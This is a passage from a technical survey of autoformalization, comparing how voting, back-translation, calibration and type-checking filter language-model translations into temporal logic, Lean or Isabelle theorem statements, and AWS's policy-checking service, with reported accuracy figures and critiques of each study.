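
The usual remedy is to fix the propositions in advance. Quansah and Bonnah supply definitions with each requirement, for example that p means "lane departure detected". Without these definitions, the share of their system's formulas equivalent to the reference fell from 27.8% to 19.3%. But even with them, general-purpose models often used names that were not in the definitions. *NL2TL* (Chen, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem by replacing specific propositions with placeholders, so the model translates only the logical structure. This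 makes candidates easy to compare, but an engineer still has to connect the placeholders to the real system, and errors in that step don't show up in the vote.

### SCP-NL2TL: withholding doubtful formulas

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SCP-NL2TL*, apply calibration to finished formulas. Their system never asks the user to choose. It either accepts a translation or withholds it, using a score that is the average of two parts:

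- *Back-translation.* GPT-5.2 turns the formula back into English. GPT-5.4 then rates how well the result matches the original sentence in logical structure, temporal operators, time limits and overall meaning. Poor ratings raise the score.
- *Agreement.* The translator produces five samples at temperature 1.0, and the system sorts them into equivalence classes. This part of the score is the share of samples outside the largest class, so it is zero if all five agree.

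The system accepts translations whose score is low enough. On labelled examples, it looks for the most permissive cutoff at which

(wrong translations accepted + 1) / (number of examples + 1) ≤ α

With 200 examples and α = 10%, the cutoff may let through at most 19 wrong translations. As before, the guarantee requires new sentences to resemble the labelled ones, but it does not require the samples to be independent.

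The guarantee limits the share of *all* sentences that lead to a formula that is both wrong and accepted. The error rate among accepted formulas can be much higher. Wang and colleagues tested three logics: LTL, signal temporal logic (STL), which adds time limits such as "within 12 to 50 time units", and SpaTiaL, which describes where objects are in relation to each other over time. With α at 10% and one cutoff per logic, the results were:

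| Logic and translator | Wrong before selection | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| STL, GPT-5.2 | 42–55% | 65% |
| LTL, GPT-5.2 | 50–65% | 100% |
| SpaTiaL, fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B | 4–31% | 11% |

The ranges cover three levels of difficulty. On STL, the system accepted about 35% of the translations. If it used its whole 10% allowance, about 29% of the accepted translations were wrong (10 out of every 35). On LTL, no single cutoff met the condition, so the system withheld everything. With a separate cutoff for each level, it could accept some translations at two of the three levels, where wrong accepted formulas made up 7.7% and 9.8% of all sentences. On the hardest SpaTiaL sentences, withholding about 23% of the translations reduced the share of sentences with a wrong accepted formula from 30.9% to 8.8%.

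In the STL test, 77.8% of translations were wrong when the five samples disagreed, and 37.5% were still wrong when they agreed. The unanimity rule would therefore have lowered the error rate only from about 48% to 37.5%. A cutoff based on agreement alone could not guarantee any α below 27%, even if it accepted only unanimous translations, so by the formula above, 161 of the 600 calibration examples were unanimous and wrong.

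The benchmark may be responsible for some of these errors. The sentences come from the dataset of Chen and colleagues, in which 114 sentences appear with conflicting reference formulas. The equivalence test was also weaker than Spot's and allowed only for reordering and a few standard rewritings, so it may have counted some correct formulas as wrong. One sentence says that "this scenario has to always hold for the first 3 to 12 time units". The system withheld a formula that applied the time limit to the whole rule. The reference applies the limit only to the consequence, but the withheld formula is a reasonable reading of the English.

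Back-translation caught a few of the errors that agreement missed. Among the unanimous STL translations, a wrong one got a worse back-translation score than a right one 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On LTL, the corresponding figure over all translations was 61% for agreement alone, 69% for back-translation alone and 71% for the two together.

Wang and colleagues also address the change of tasks that undid ConformalNL2LTL's guarantee. Before translation, a filter compares each sentence with typical ones from the calibration source and rejects those that look too different. They set the cutoff on STL sentences of one difficulty level and tested it on another, in all six combinations. Without the filter, wrong accepted formulas made up 6.4% to 15.1% of the test sentences, and four combinations exceeded the 10% limit. With the filter, the only combination to exceed it was the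 one where the cutoff came from the hardest sentences and the test used those of middle difficulty. The test sentences looked so much like the calibration sentences that the filter made no difference, and the share stayed at 15.1%.

### How accurate models were in 2026

Newcomb and Ochoa took their 15 requirements from seven real specification documents, and judged by hand whether each formula had the right meaning:

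| Model | Right on one try | At least one of five right | Pairs of samples with the same form |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 83% | 93% | 37% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 81% | 93% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 87% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73% | 93% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B | 69% | 93% | 50% |
| GPT 5-mini | 63% | 87% | 43% |

The leading developers have since released stronger models. A better way of choosing among five samples could gain at most the difference between the first two columns, which is 12 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5. On two of the 15 requirements, all five of that model's samples were wrong.

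Some requirements were much harder than others, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory assumes. For two requirements, all 30 formulas were right. Another requirement was that only the user who started a call may talk and that others may only listen. The models often formalized only half of this rule, so just 27% of their formulas were right. Across all models and requirements, about 25% of formulas were wrong. If errors were independent, two formulas for the same requirement, each from a randomly chosen model, would both be wrong 6% of the time. The published success rates for each requirement give about twice that, 13%, though 15 requirements are too few for a precise estimate.

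Accuracy was much lower in other tests. GPT-5.2 got between 35% and 50% of the LTL sentences right in the SCP-NL2TL experiment, compared with 83% here. The two experiments used different sentences and different standards for a correct answer. Newcomb and Ochoa accepted any formula that captured the requirement's meaning, while Wang and colleagues required a match with one reference formula, even for an ambiguous sentence.

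Quansah and Bonnah also required equivalence to a single reference, on a test set drawn from 218,871 requirements in 13 fields, from aerospace to medical devices. The system they trained for the task got 27.8% right. The best general-purpose model they tried, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, got 15.4% with five worked examples in the prompt. Spot and the parser could reject 28% of the trained system's wrong formulas as malformed, impossible to satisfy or always true. The other 72% were sensible but expressed a different requirement. In a sample of 100 of these, the most common fault, at 41%, was an operator applied to the wrong part of the sentence.

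## Theorem statements: choosing among ten by proved equivalence

Given enough time and memory, a program such as Spot can always determine whether two LTL formulas are equivalent. No program can do this for theorem statements in general. If a prover fails to prove two statements equivalent, they may still be equivalent. Li and colleagues nevertheless used such proofs for voting in the first full version of the method for theorem statements. The model writes ten candidates, provers sort them into equivalence classes, and the system favours candidates from the largest class.

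The work started from the difference between formalizing a statement once and formalizing it ten times. With GPT-4, the share of problems with at least one correct candidate among ten was 19.5 to 26.5 percentage points higher than the share that a single candidate got right. A perfect way of choosing among the ten would gain all of those points. Sampling more than ten added little.

### Comparing two statements

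The system compares assumptions and conclusions separately so that it doesn't treat all provable statements as equivalent. This only makes sense if the assumptions don't contradict each other, since everything follows from a contradiction. A prover can test for a contradiction by trying to derive 0 = 1 from the assumptions.

Variable names are an obstacle here, as they were for LTL, because one candidate may write x and y where another writes a and b. Five variables can be matched with five others in 120 ways, and ten with ten others in more than 3.6 million. Trying every pairing soon takes too long, so Li and colleagues use two shortcuts.

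If the conclusion is an equation or inequality between numbers, the system moves everything to one side and gives that side a new name, α. For 0.666… times 6, the conclusion x · y = 4 becomes α = 0, and the assumptions gain the line α = x · y − 4. The comparison then ignores x and y and looks only at what the assumptions imply about α. GPT-4's four candidates come out like this:

| Value given to 0.666… | What the assumptions imply |
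|---|---|
| 2/3 (variables x and y) | α = 0 |
| 2/3 (variables a and b) | α = 0 |
| 0.66 | α = −0.04 |
| 0.6666 | α = −0.0004 |

The two right candidates form a class, each wrong one is alone, and the right class wins with two votes of four.

Other conclusions, such as "this number is even", do require matching the variables. The system counts the letter changes needed to turn one name into another, finds the pairings with the best overall fit, and tries only the top few. It then passes both statements to twelve of Isabelle's automatic proof methods, one of which can search for up to 300 seconds, and to two SMT solvers, Z3 and CVC5. Ten candidates make 45 pairs, but the system can skip many of them. If A is equivalent to B and B to C, it doesn't need to compare A with C.

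The α shortcut partly undoes the separation of assumptions from conclusions. Li and colleagues note that the trivial statement "4 = 4" counts as equivalent to the correct formalization. The table shows why, since 4 − 4 is also 0. The statement "if x = 1/3 and y = 12, then x · y = 4" would also count as equivalent. When the assumptions fix a single value and the conclusion states that value, every true statement gives α = 0, whether or not it formalizes the right problem. False statements give many different values of α, so they fall into different classes. On such problems the vote mostly selects true statements, including irrelevant ones. This is still useful because the prompt includes the answer, and most mistranslations make that answer wrong.

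### A second score from back-translation

To catch statements like "4 = 4", Li and colleagues added a second score. The language model translates each candidate back into English. BERT, a Google language model from 2018, then converts the original problem and the back-translation into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The score is the similarity of the two lists. "Four equals four" differs greatly in meaning from a question about a recurring decimal, so it should score low. The researchers concede that embeddings can miss a change to a single symbol that alters the whole problem.

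The first score is the share of the ten candidates that belong to the candidate's class. The system rescales both scores so that each sums to 1 over the ten candidates, and ranks the candidates by

w · log(class score) + (1 − w) · log(back-translation score)

Li and colleagues chose w = 0.5, which amounts to multiplying the two scores. They picked this value after seeing results on one of their two test sets, though any value from 0.32 to 0.6 worked about as well. Other researchers later tested both scores on cloud security rules.

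### What the vote gained

The test used 400 competition problems from MATH and 488 Olympiad-level problems from miniF2F, which come with reference formalizations. Newer models have long since replaced all five models tested. In the table, "own choice" is the candidate the model gave the highest probability. The probabilities weren't available for Codex and GPT-4, so the researchers asked them to rank the candidates instead.

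| Model | MATH, own choice | MATH, largest class | miniF2F, own choice | miniF2F, largest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 18.1% | 26.7% | 7.5% | 14.5% |
| Llemma-34B | 33.4% | 41.1% | 21.3% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 37.3% | 42.4% | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Codex | 43.8% | 46.1% | 30.0% | 36.5% |
| GPT-4 | 37.5% | 42.0% | 32.9% | 41.1% |

The vote helped in all ten comparisons. Adding the back-translation score brought GPT-4 to 45.3% on MATH and 43.6% on miniF2F, which is 7.8 and 10.7 points above its own choice. A perfect selector would have gained around twenty points or more over a single attempt.

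Choosing a candidate that the provers could prove worked much worse than comparing candidates with each other. With GPT-4, it formalized only 24.5% of the MATH problems correctly, because the provers could not prove most high-school problems even when the statement was correct. Proving that two versions of a problem are equivalent is usually easier than solving the problem.

The MATH figures are more reliable evidence than the miniF2F figures. Li and colleagues judged the MATH formalizations by hand, while a miniF2F candidate counted as correct only if the provers could show that it was equivalent to the reference. The same provers determined both the votes and the scores. A correct candidate written in a form they handle badly gets few votes and is also scored as wrong, so the vote favours candidates that the provers can match to the reference. Some references were also wrong. One Olympiad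 problem is about positive whole numbers, but its reference also covers 0, where it assumes that f(0) is positive and concludes that f(0) is 0.

### The hardest problems

MATH grades its problems from 1 to 5 by difficulty. Converted from percentages into numbers of problems, GPT-4's results were:

| Level | Problems | Right, own choice | Right, largest class | Right, both scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
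| 1 | 37 | 24 | 25 | 28 |
| 2 | 70 | 31 | 33 | 37 |
| 3 | 91 | 44 | 52 | 49 |
| 4 | 91 | 24 | 31 | 37 |
| 5 | 111 | 27 | 27 | 30 |

The vote gained 18 problems, 15 of them at levels 3 and 4. At level 5 it gained nothing, and accuracy stayed at 24.3%. This looks like what Eckhardt and Lee's difficulty model would predict, with voting no longer helping where most samples are wrong.

Low accuracy alone can't explain the result at level 5, because GPT-4 started from almost the same accuracy at level 4, 26.3%, and the vote still gained seven problems there. Perhaps GPT-4's wrong formulas mostly differed from one another at level 4, which lets a right formula win with a minority of the votes, but were equivalent at level 5. This is a guess, because Li and colleagues didn't report how often wrong candidates were equivalent. It is also possible that at level 5 none of the ten candidates was right,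 or that several were right but the provers failed to prove them equivalent. The vote may also have corrected some level 5 problems and spoiled as many others, since the gain of zero is a net figure. With about a hundred problems per level, part of the difference could be chance.

When the system had to offer two formalizations instead of one, it chose the second by removing the winning class and taking the best of the remaining candidates. This raised GPT-4's accuracy on MATH from 42.0% to 50.7%, so for about 35 of the 400 problems the first choice was wrong and the second was right. Some of these were probably ties, but in the others a larger class of wrong candidates must have outvoted the right one, as happens when candidates share an error.

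When Li and colleagues repeated the test with only two of Isabelle's simplest proof methods, the number of equivalences proved per problem fell from 2.33 to 2.13 and accuracy hardly changed. The full set of provers was barely better than these two methods, so the comparison is little evidence of what a much stronger prover would do. Even the full set failed on some very easy pairs. For example, two statements that "2 divides 4ⁿ" differed only in the spaces around the exponent sign, but the provers could not establish that the 4 was the same kind of number in both.

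The figure of 2.33 also suggests that the winning margins were small. Proving all ten candidates equivalent takes at least nine proofs, so the largest class must often have had only two or three members, and a unanimity rule would hardly ever have given an answer. A class that small can be enough to pick a better candidate than the model's own choice, but it is weak evidence that the candidate is correct.

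### Checking types before voting

Lean and Isabelle give every expression a type, such as real number, set or group. They reject a statement that uses an undefined name or applies an operation to the wrong type of object. This check is fast and needs no reference. Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, drew 50 samples per problem, discarded those that failed Lean's check, and only then chose among the rest. On the test half of ProofNet#, their corrected set of undergraduate exercises, they judged GPT-4o's results by hand:

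| Method | Right |
|---|---|
| One attempt at temperature 0 | 31.0% |
| 50 samples, random choice among those that type-check | 42.9% |
| Same, but the most common text | 44.6% |
| Same, but the text most similar to the others | 45.1% |

The filter accounted for 11.9 of the 14.1 points gained. Agreement among the statements that passed it added at most 2.2 points, or about four problems. Agreement added more for Llemma-7B, a weaker model, where choosing the most similar text raised accuracy from 21.2% to 29.3%.

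None of these choices used proved equivalence. But Poiroux and colleagues rebuilt Li and colleagues' vote for Lean and tried it on two small models with up to 50 samples. The vote did no better than counting identical texts and took far more computation.

This is surprising, since comparing wording misses so many equivalent formulas. The equivalence test is probably the reason. When Poiroux and colleagues compared candidates with reference formalizations, their test recognized only 48.3% of the right ones, and only 29.6% where the reference was long. A test that misses so many equivalences splits the support for a right answer almost as badly as comparing texts does. The test also occasionally accepted statements that meant different things. One reference stated that if a whole number a divides b among the Gaussian integers (complex numbers with whole-number parts), then a also divides b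 among the ordinary integers. A candidate stated only that if a divides b, then a divides b. Lean could easily prove each statement from the other, so the test counted them as equivalent.

Poiroux and colleagues also report results for an ensemble, with samples from more than one model. A random choice among its type-checking samples was right 33.2% of the time, and the text most similar to the others was right 48.4% of the time. This gain of 15 points, compared with two for a single model, may have come from avoiding the weaker models' samples rather than from any greater value of agreement between models. The final result was only 3.3 points better than GPT-4o alone.

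### Statements that type-check and are still wrong

Statements that pass the filter and go to a vote can be well formed but differ in meaning from the original. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) gives an example from first-year analysis: "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." (On the real line, a compact set is closed and bounded.) A correct formalization assumes that the set is compact and nonempty. Without the second assumption, the statement still type-checks but is too strong. It also covers the empty set, where it is false because a function on the empty set has no values and so no maximum.

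The English sentence doesn't state that the set is nonempty either, since mathematicians take that for granted. A model that translates the sentence word by word will omit the assumption, and may do so in many samples. Ten candidates could plausibly agree on a false theorem this way, though nobody has measured how often translations of this sentence share the omission.

Mohammad and Sheikh tested a leading autoformalizer, which they don't name, and found that 19.4% of its statements were unfaithful. They then sampled several candidates, scored them by checking what each one implied, and kept the best. This lowered the error rate to only about 14%, however many candidates they sampled. They reached 8.7% only by showing the model a consequence that its statement got wrong and asking for a new statement.

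Type-checker feedback can increase the number of unfaithful formalizations that type-check. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) gave 227 statements from university textbooks to GPT-5.2. In one attempt, 54 of its formalizations type-checked, and two language-model judges accepted 45 of those as faithful. When the model could run Lean and repair its errors, 203 type-checked and the judges accepted 127, so the number that type-checked but failed the judges rose from 9 to 76. With further tools for searching and drafting, 198 type-checked, and human reviewers confirmed that at least 54 of those (27%) were wrong.

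One of these errors came from a convention in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. The textbook states that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as 0, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every assumption in the formalization but doesn't contain the identity. The two judges gave this statement 6 and 10 out of 10, and the three human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2.

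The judges usually agreed; across all the systems tested, Gemini-2.5-Pro accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 statements that GPT-5.2 accepted. Zhang and colleagues do not treat this as independent confirmation, because different models tend to make the same errors. The independent check came from human reviewers, who upheld about 96% of the acceptances they examined.

The newest models do far better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with one attempt and no tools, each produced type-checking formalizations for about 95% of the 227 statements. GPT-5.2, acting as the only judge, rejected 54 of these. Two other model-based checkers reviewed the rejections and found that four were translation errors and the rest were due to mistakes by the judge or in the textbook. The known error rates are therefore 0.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 1.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. The true rates may be higher, because nobody reviewed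 the statements that GPT-5.2 accepted. The textbooks are also public, so both models may have seen them in training.

In *The Signal-Coverage Matrix*, Dai, Yan and Lin (2026) ran DeepSeek V4-Pro on the 186 ProofNet# test problems and had Claude Opus 4.7 compare the results with the references. With one attempt per problem, 111 statements type-checked, and 16 of those (14%) were wrong. Taking the first type-checking sample out of four for each problem gave 142 statements, of which 11 (8%) were wrong.

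In another run, the model could revise its statements after seeing Lean's error messages. Fourteen of the 16 problems that had a wrong statement now got a right one, but eight other problems got a wrong one. The two that stayed wrong both had faulty references. One asks for a proof that 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n is never a whole number, but its reference adds up copies of 1/(n + 2).

So the model makes most of these mistakes only some of the time, which is encouraging for voting. However, the runs used different procedures, and Dai and colleagues did not draw many samples from one prompt, so they could not measure how often wrong statements were equivalent. Opus might also have overlooked errors that the two models share.

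Some errors can be found by testing a single formalization, without comparing candidates. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*, take problems that have exactly one answer and try to prove several different answers from the same formalization. If two answers can be proved, the formalization is wrong. One problem asks how many children can share 12 sweets if each gets four. The autoformalizer dropped the condition about four sweets and required only that the answer divide 12, so Lean accepted proofs for both 3 and 6.

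This check flagged 1.8% of the problems formalized by GPT-5.6 Sol and 5.4% of the statements from three open-weight autoformalizers. For those three, the provers could prove an answer for only 46% of the statements, so the flagged ones made up about 12% of the statements that the check could test. That 12% is a minimum for the share of faulty statements, because the check finds only statements that are too weak to single out one answer and misses any mistranslation with exactly one provable answer.

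## Company policies: Amazon's rule that three translations must agree

Li and colleagues' provers matched so few theorem statements that a unanimity rule would hardly ever have accepted one. The rule suits company policies better, because every translation can draw on one fixed list of variables. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division, sells a service that applies the rule by default. The service, Automated Reasoning checks (ARc), tests a chatbot's answers against a company's written policy, such as an airline's refund rules. AWS opened it to all customers in August 2025. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, most of them AWS employees, describes how the service works and how often it goes wrong.

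### From a policy document to a policy model

ARc has two stages, and the first runs once for each policy. A language model reads the document piece by piece and writes rules for an SMT solver, along with variables that each have an English description. One rule in AWS's documentation is (isFullTime and tenureMonths > 12) → eligibleForParentalLeave. If a formula is malformed, the model gets the error message and tries again. The system then combines the variables and rules from all the pieces into a *policy model*, merging variables that seem to mean the same thing. The policy model for a 274-page document had 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules.

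The system writes only one policy model, so there is no vote at this stage. The safeguard is optional human review. Reviewers can read the rules in templated English, look at automatic warnings about contradictory rules, and run test questions.

### Checking an answer

The second stage runs every time the chatbot answers. A language model translates the question and answer into a premise P, which holds the facts given, and a conclusion C, which holds what the answer claims. The solver then compares both with the policy model and returns a verdict:

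- *Valid*: if the rules and P hold, C must be true.
- *Invalid*: if the rules and P hold, C must be false.
- *Satisfiable*: C can be true or false.
- *Impossible*: P contradicts the rules.

An and colleagues illustrate this with a park's admission policy. Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off, but any discount carries a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half of the fee with credits, which are worth $1 each, cost 60 cents each and are sold in fives. Using credits caps the discount at 25%. A tax of 10% applies to "the final expense". A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and the chatbot tells her that she doesn't have enough.

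The premise is that the visitor is a senior, that it is low season and that she has $35.40. The conclusion is that she may not enter. The solver returns "satisfiable", because the result depends on whether she buys credits:

| | No credits | 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the senior discount | $22.50 | $28.125 |
| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
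| What she spends before tax | $32.50 | $9 for credits + $23.125 |
| What she spends with tax | $35.75 | $35.34 |

The chatbot was wrong, and ARc can show the visitor how to get in. When An and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 the same question directly, both accepted the chatbot's answer. Sonnet considered credits but ruled them out because of the lower discount.

### The confidence score

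To guard against wrong translations, ARc has three language models translate each question and answer. Every premise and conclusion that any of them produces gets a confidence score:

confidence(P, C) = the share of translations that entail P → C and do not entail "not P"

A translation entails a formula if the formula is true in every situation that fits the translation. The second condition is needed because a false premise implies anything. Without it, a translation that ruled out P would count in favour of every conclusion drawn from P.

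If all three models translate the park conversation identically, the score is 3/3. If one translation instead has the conclusion that the visitor may enter, ARc keeps both versions, with scores of 2/3 and 1/3.

Entailment is looser than equivalence because it can run in one direction only. Suppose two models translate an answer as "the employee is eligible for leave" and the third as "the employee is eligible, and the leave is paid". The third translation entails the other two, so "eligible" scores 3/3, while "eligible and paid" scores only 1/3. (Acar and Goldweber's later work on cloud security rules uses entailment to sort whole candidates.)

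By default, any score below 3/3 produces the finding "translation ambiguous". ARc then shows two of the competing translations and a situation in which they differ. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, the overall result for an answer is its worst finding, and ambiguity ranks worst, so one translation that differs from the others is enough to block approval. If every pair from every translation has full support, the translations all entail one another, so the default setting amounts to requiring unanimity. Customers can lower the threshold.

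The three translators appear to be different models rather than three samples from one. An and colleagues write that ARc compares translations "across diverse models", and AWS states that multiple foundation models each produce a translation independently. Neither source names the models, so outsiders can't tell whether they come from different developers or how accurate each one is.

### What unanimity gained

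An and colleagues tested ARc on questions from *ConditionalQA* (2021), a dataset about British public policies such as visa rules, where an answer often holds only under certain conditions. They kept 377 right answers and made 172 wrong ones by dropping a condition from a right answer, reversing its claim or merging contradictory conditions. Another 14 wrong answers were to questions that the document doesn't answer. ARc checked each of the 563 answers three times against policy models that nobody had reviewed, making 1,689 decisions in total.

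| Translations that must agree | Wrong answers approved, of 558 | Right answers approved, of 1,131 | Approvals that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one made | 27 | 317 (28.0%) | 92.2% |
| Two of three | 14 | 191 (16.9%) | 93.2% |
| Three of three | 10 | 169 (14.9%) | 94.4% |

The paper's main measure is what it calls soundness:

soundness = 1 − (wrong answers approved / all answers checked)

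Requiring all three translations to agree raised the share of answers not wrongly approved from 98.4% to 99.4%, past the researchers' target of 99%. This measure counts every refusal as a success, so a system that approved nothing would score 100%. One that approved everything would still score 67% on this test, because two thirds of the answers were right. An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure favors refusals, and also report recall, the share of right answers approved.

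AWS's advertising is less careful. *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", and *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) makes a similar claim. In the test, only the unanimity rule's soundness was near 99%. The rule detected 14.9% of correct responses, and 42.4% of its decisions were accurate.

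With one translation, 7.8% of approved answers were wrong, compared with 5.6% when three had to agree, a difference small enough to be chance. In the first version of the paper, which Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) published under the same title, requiring unanimity on 522 items cut wrong approvals from 22 to 13 but right ones from 332 to 163, so the share of approvals that were right fell from 93.8% to 92.6%. Unanimity reduced the number of wrong approvals mainly by reducing the number of approvals, and together the two tests are hardly evidence that an answer backed by three translations is more reliable than an answer backed by one.

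### Ten wrong approvals where independence predicts none

With one translation, ARc approved 27 of 558 wrong answers, or 4.84%. If three translators each erred independently at this rate, all three would be wrong with probability 0.0484³, and the test would have produced about 0.06 wrong approvals. It produced ten, roughly 160 times as many.

The two-of-three result also doesn't fit independence. If errors were independent, there would be 3.8 wrong approvals when two of three translations must agree, and requiring the third to agree would cut that number about sixtyfold. The actual number fell only from 14 to 10. The results fit better if we assume that ten of the decisions contain an error that affects every translator, and that each translator makes about 17 further errors on its own. Under that assumption, there would be 11 or 12 wrong approvals when two of three must agree and 10 when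 all three must.

An error that reaches every translator most likely comes from the policy model. In the park example, the verdict depends on what "the final expense" means. ARc's policy model applies tax to the money the visitor spends. If it had applied tax to the full fee of $38.125, the visit with 15 credits would cost $35.94, and $35.40 would not be enough with or without the credits. The solver would have found the chatbot's answer valid. All three translations would still have been the same as before, with a confidence of 3/3, because translators only record the visitor's age, season and budget.

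Translators also depend on the policy model for their vocabulary. AWS calls the variable descriptions "the single most important factor in translation accuracy". If tenureMonths is described only as "How long the employee has worked", one translator may fail to convert two years into 24 months, and the other two may make the same mistake because they read the same description. The policy model may also lack a variable that the translators need. In AWS's example, a student claims the right to hand in homework late "because I have a fake doctor's note". If no variable records whether a note is genuine, ARc may approve the claim, though it will probably list the fake note as a part it could not translate.

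The policy model is one possible cause. Another is that some questions are hard for every translator, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory. Some labels may also be wrong, because an answer could still be right after someone altered it by rule.

The factor of 160 is also open to doubt because the 558 decisions come from only 186 answers, each checked three times. The ten wrong approvals could therefore represent anywhere from four to ten separate failures, depending on how many were repeat approvals of the same answer.

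The calculation also assumes that all three translators are as good as the one in the single-translation test. An and colleagues don't report error rates for each model, so the other two may be worse. But independent errors would produce ten wrong approvals only if each of the other two approved about 61% of wrong answers. That rate is implausible, given that the system approved only 28% of right answers with a single translation.

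So the errors of the service as a whole are far from independent. This test can't establish whether language models misread the same sentences, because faults in the policy models could account for all ten wrong approvals. Finding out would require repeating the test with reviewed policy models and publishing what each translator wrote. Outsiders can't do this yet because the altered dataset isn't public.

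### LINC: voting on verdicts

*LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023), one system in An and colleagues' comparison, has no shared policy model. It used one language model to formalize a whole problem, premises and conclusion together, ten times at a temperature of 0.8. A theorem prover labelled the conclusion of each version true, false or uncertain, and the most common label became the final answer.

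This is a vote on verdicts, not on formulas. With only three possible verdicts, two different mistakes will often lead to the same one. A mistake can also leave the verdict unchanged. If a translator recorded the park visitor as a younger adult, she would pay $41.25 without credits and $34.65 with 15 of them, so the verdict would still be "satisfiable". A vote on verdicts would count this translation as agreeing with the correct one, while ARc's confidence score would fall below 3/3. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) presents a trained checker for wrong formalizations of this kind.

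Olausson and colleagues tested LINC with GPT-4 on 182 logic problems written by experts. When LINC answered "true" or "false", it was right 93% of the time, compared with 81% for GPT-4 reasoning in ordinary language. But LINC found only 60% of the true and false conclusions, while GPT-4 alone found 75%, because formalization tends to lose information. In one problem, a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and Harry read *Walden*. GPT-4's formulas left out the fact that Harry is a person, so the prover could not prove that he gained knowledge, and LINC answered "uncertain". A lost fact usually prevents a proof and seldom creates a false one. This probably also explains part of ARc's low recall even with a single translation, since a missing fact turns "valid" into "satisfiable".

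Voting helped LINC partly because ten attempts were likely to include at least one well-formed formalization. About 13% of GPT-4's formalizations contained syntax errors, as did 38% of those from a smaller model, StarCoder+. Voting didn't help when the models reasoned in ordinary language on these problems.

Changing the whole method of reasoning removed most of the shared errors. There were 74 problems on which at least one of the two methods failed, but only 21 on which both did. In 16 of those 21, the researchers found that the problem itself was ambiguous or faulty. One premise, for example, was that Ben is "either from The Simpsons or funny", which leaves open whether he could be both.

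In An and colleagues' test, LINC approved one wrong answer and 75 right ones. At ARc's ratio of ten wrong approvals to 169 right ones, LINC would have approved four or five wrong answers. LINC formalizes the policy afresh in every sample, so one misreading does not necessarily affect every vote. The result is therefore consistent with the suspicion that the shared policy model causes many of ARc's errors. The evidence is weak, though, because the counts are tiny and LINC could not produce a usable formalization in 696 of the 1,689 decisions, so it may have approved only the easiest answers.

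### Reviewing an airline's policy by hand

An and colleagues also tried removing errors from a policy model directly. They formalized the refund policy of the airline Ryanair twice, once without review and once with several hours of work by people, and tested both versions on 62 statements and answers:

| | Wrong answers approved, of 18 | Right answers approved, of 44 |
|---|---|---|
| Without review | 2 | 11 (25%) |
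| With review | 0 | 20 (45.5%) |

Review improved both numbers, whereas requiring unanimity had improved one and worsened the other. This would be expected if faults in the policy model were blocking right answers as well as letting wrong ones through. But the evidence is thin, because zero errors out of 18 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 15%. The reviewers had also used some of the test questions while revising the rules, and only about a third of the questions were new.

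Some of the faults came from the formalization. The policy begins with a broad rule that passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated get no refund, and lists exceptions much later. The language model's formula for the broad rule was too strong because it left out the exceptions. When a test answer promised a refund to a passenger whom the airline had denied boarding, the broad rule and the exception contradicted each other, and ARc returned "impossible" along with the two rules. The reviewers found this verdict a reliable sign of a faulty rule.

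Other faults were in the policy itself. Passengers "may be entitled" to a refund if their departure is at least five hours late, but the policy doesn't make clear whether this includes passengers who took the delayed flight anyway. It is also unclear what happens when a death occurs on the day of travel rather than before it. Bayless and colleagues write that only people with authority over the policy can interpret it definitively.

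### The case for refusing most right answers

At its default setting, ARc withheld approval from 85% of the right answers in the main test. An and colleagues defend this by arguing that wrongly approving an answer can do much more harm than failing to approve a right one. If a bank's chatbot wrongly tells customers that they qualify for a loan at 0% interest, and ARc approves the answer, the bank may face repeated consequences. If ARc fails to approve a right answer, the chatbot can revise it or pass the customer to a member of staff. An and colleagues also report that AWS's customers, who run chatbots with thousands of conversations a day, asked for a limit on wrong approvals per request, which soundness measures.

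How good this bargain is depends on how often the chatbot errs. Suppose that it gives 1,000 answers, of which 950 are right, and that ARc performs as it did in the test:

| | One translation | Three of three |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers approved | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Right answers approved | 266 | 142 |
| Answers left for revision or staff | 732 | 857 |

Requiring unanimity prevents one or two wrong approvals but withholds approval from another 124 right answers, about 80 for each wrong approval prevented. The rule may be reasonable for loan decisions, but it would be far too strict for questions about opening hours.

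Fewer answers go unapproved if the chatbot can repair them. In a test on human-reviewed policies from six businesses, a language model rewrote unapproved answers using ARc's feedback. After three rounds, the share of answers that ARc itself judged valid had risen from 9% to 46%. But rewriting an answer until a checker approves it also gives the checker more chances to approve a wrong one.

An and colleagues examined this risk on the British policy questions, where ten rounds of revision increased the number of approved answers from 55 to 123. A panel of three language-model judges would have rejected roughly 50 of the 123. That panel also rejects most correct answers, so the true number of errors is probably lower, but no person checked all the answers. The human labels cover only the 14 questions that the documents don't answer. ARc approved a revised answer to one of these, while a single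 Claude Sonnet 3.7 judge approved answers to all 14.

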